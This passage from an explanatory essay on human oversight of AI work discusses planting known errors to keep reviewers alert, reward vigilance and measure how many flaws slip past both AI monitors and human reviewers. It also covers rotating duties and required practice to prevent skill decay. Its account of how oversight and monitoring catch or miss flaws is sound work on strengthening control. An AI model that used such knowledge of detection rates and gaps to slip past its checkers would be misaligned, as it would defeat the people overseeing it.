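The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When students searched for both T's and O's, they improved more on the letter that was planted more often. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew students' eyes towards similar shapes, but did not make them inspect more of the display. A final experiment suggested that planted targets help because people come to expect more targets, not because of the feedback alone. Planted arithmetic errors would probably help an overseer find real ones,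 but do little to help her find invented citations.

Other remedies have a worse record. Becker and colleagues describe earlier studies in which making people wait before answering did not solve the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. An approval button that makes an overseer wait ten seconds may therefore achieve very little.

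Planted errors could also solve the problem of paying for vigilance, because the employer knows where they are and can reward an overseer for catching them. If a share *s* of tasks contain planted errors, the bonus for each catch must be at least *c*/*s* to make checking worthwhile. But the employer pays it on only a share *s* of tasks, so the average cost is about *c* per task, which is the cost of the effort. This works only if the overseer can't tell planted errors from real ones, and the employer would also need to penalise false alarms so that the overseer doesn't report everything.

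Employers can use the same errors to measure oversight. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies record what share of planted flaws get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. Small samples give rough estimates, though. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted flaws, their detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, add that the result applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

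The experiments on constant reliability suggest varying the number of planted errors, perhaps with a few in one hour and many in the next. The overseer would then face the changing conditions that kept people alert in the flight simulator, and no extra errors would be released as long as someone removed the planted ones afterwards. None of these studies tested planting errors in varying numbers.

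### Rotating duties and keeping skills

Another idea is to switch people between overseeing a task and doing it themselves. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues (1992) gave people three flight tasks and had them alternate between ten minutes with one task automated and ten minutes doing all three by hand. Automating one task generally helped with the others, although the benefit faded with practice. Returning to manual control did no measurable harm.

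That makes rotation practical, but it doesn't show that rotation prevents complacency. Participants reported noticing only 25% to 50% of the automation's deviations, depending on the task, and the study had no comparison group that supervised it without a break. The evidence is better for giving overseers time with no competing work, since constant reliability did no harm when monitoring was the only task. But people also miss rare targets when searching is their only task, so this wouldn't replace planted errors.

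Doing the work by hand also maintains the skill needed to check it. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in doctors' effort could explain part of the fall.

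Gan and Gan also model an organisation that decides how much practice to give its human checkers. With a less informative automated checker, people and software together catch 86.8% of errors, and people alone still catch 75.0% when the software first fails. With the most informative checker, people and software together catch 99.3%, but people alone catch only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation no longer finds practice worthwhile. Even if people's detection rate stayed that low throughout each failure, the organisation would catch more errors overall with the most informative checker unless it was unavailable more than about 19% of the time. That checker is a poor choice mainly where a few missed errors during a failure could be disastrous.

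Some regulators therefore require practice. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in their type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. An overseer could follow a similar rule for the tasks her AI does well. The first expense assistant's overseer could process a few domestic claims by hand each month, so that she would still recognise an error in such a claim if an update changed where the assistant fails.
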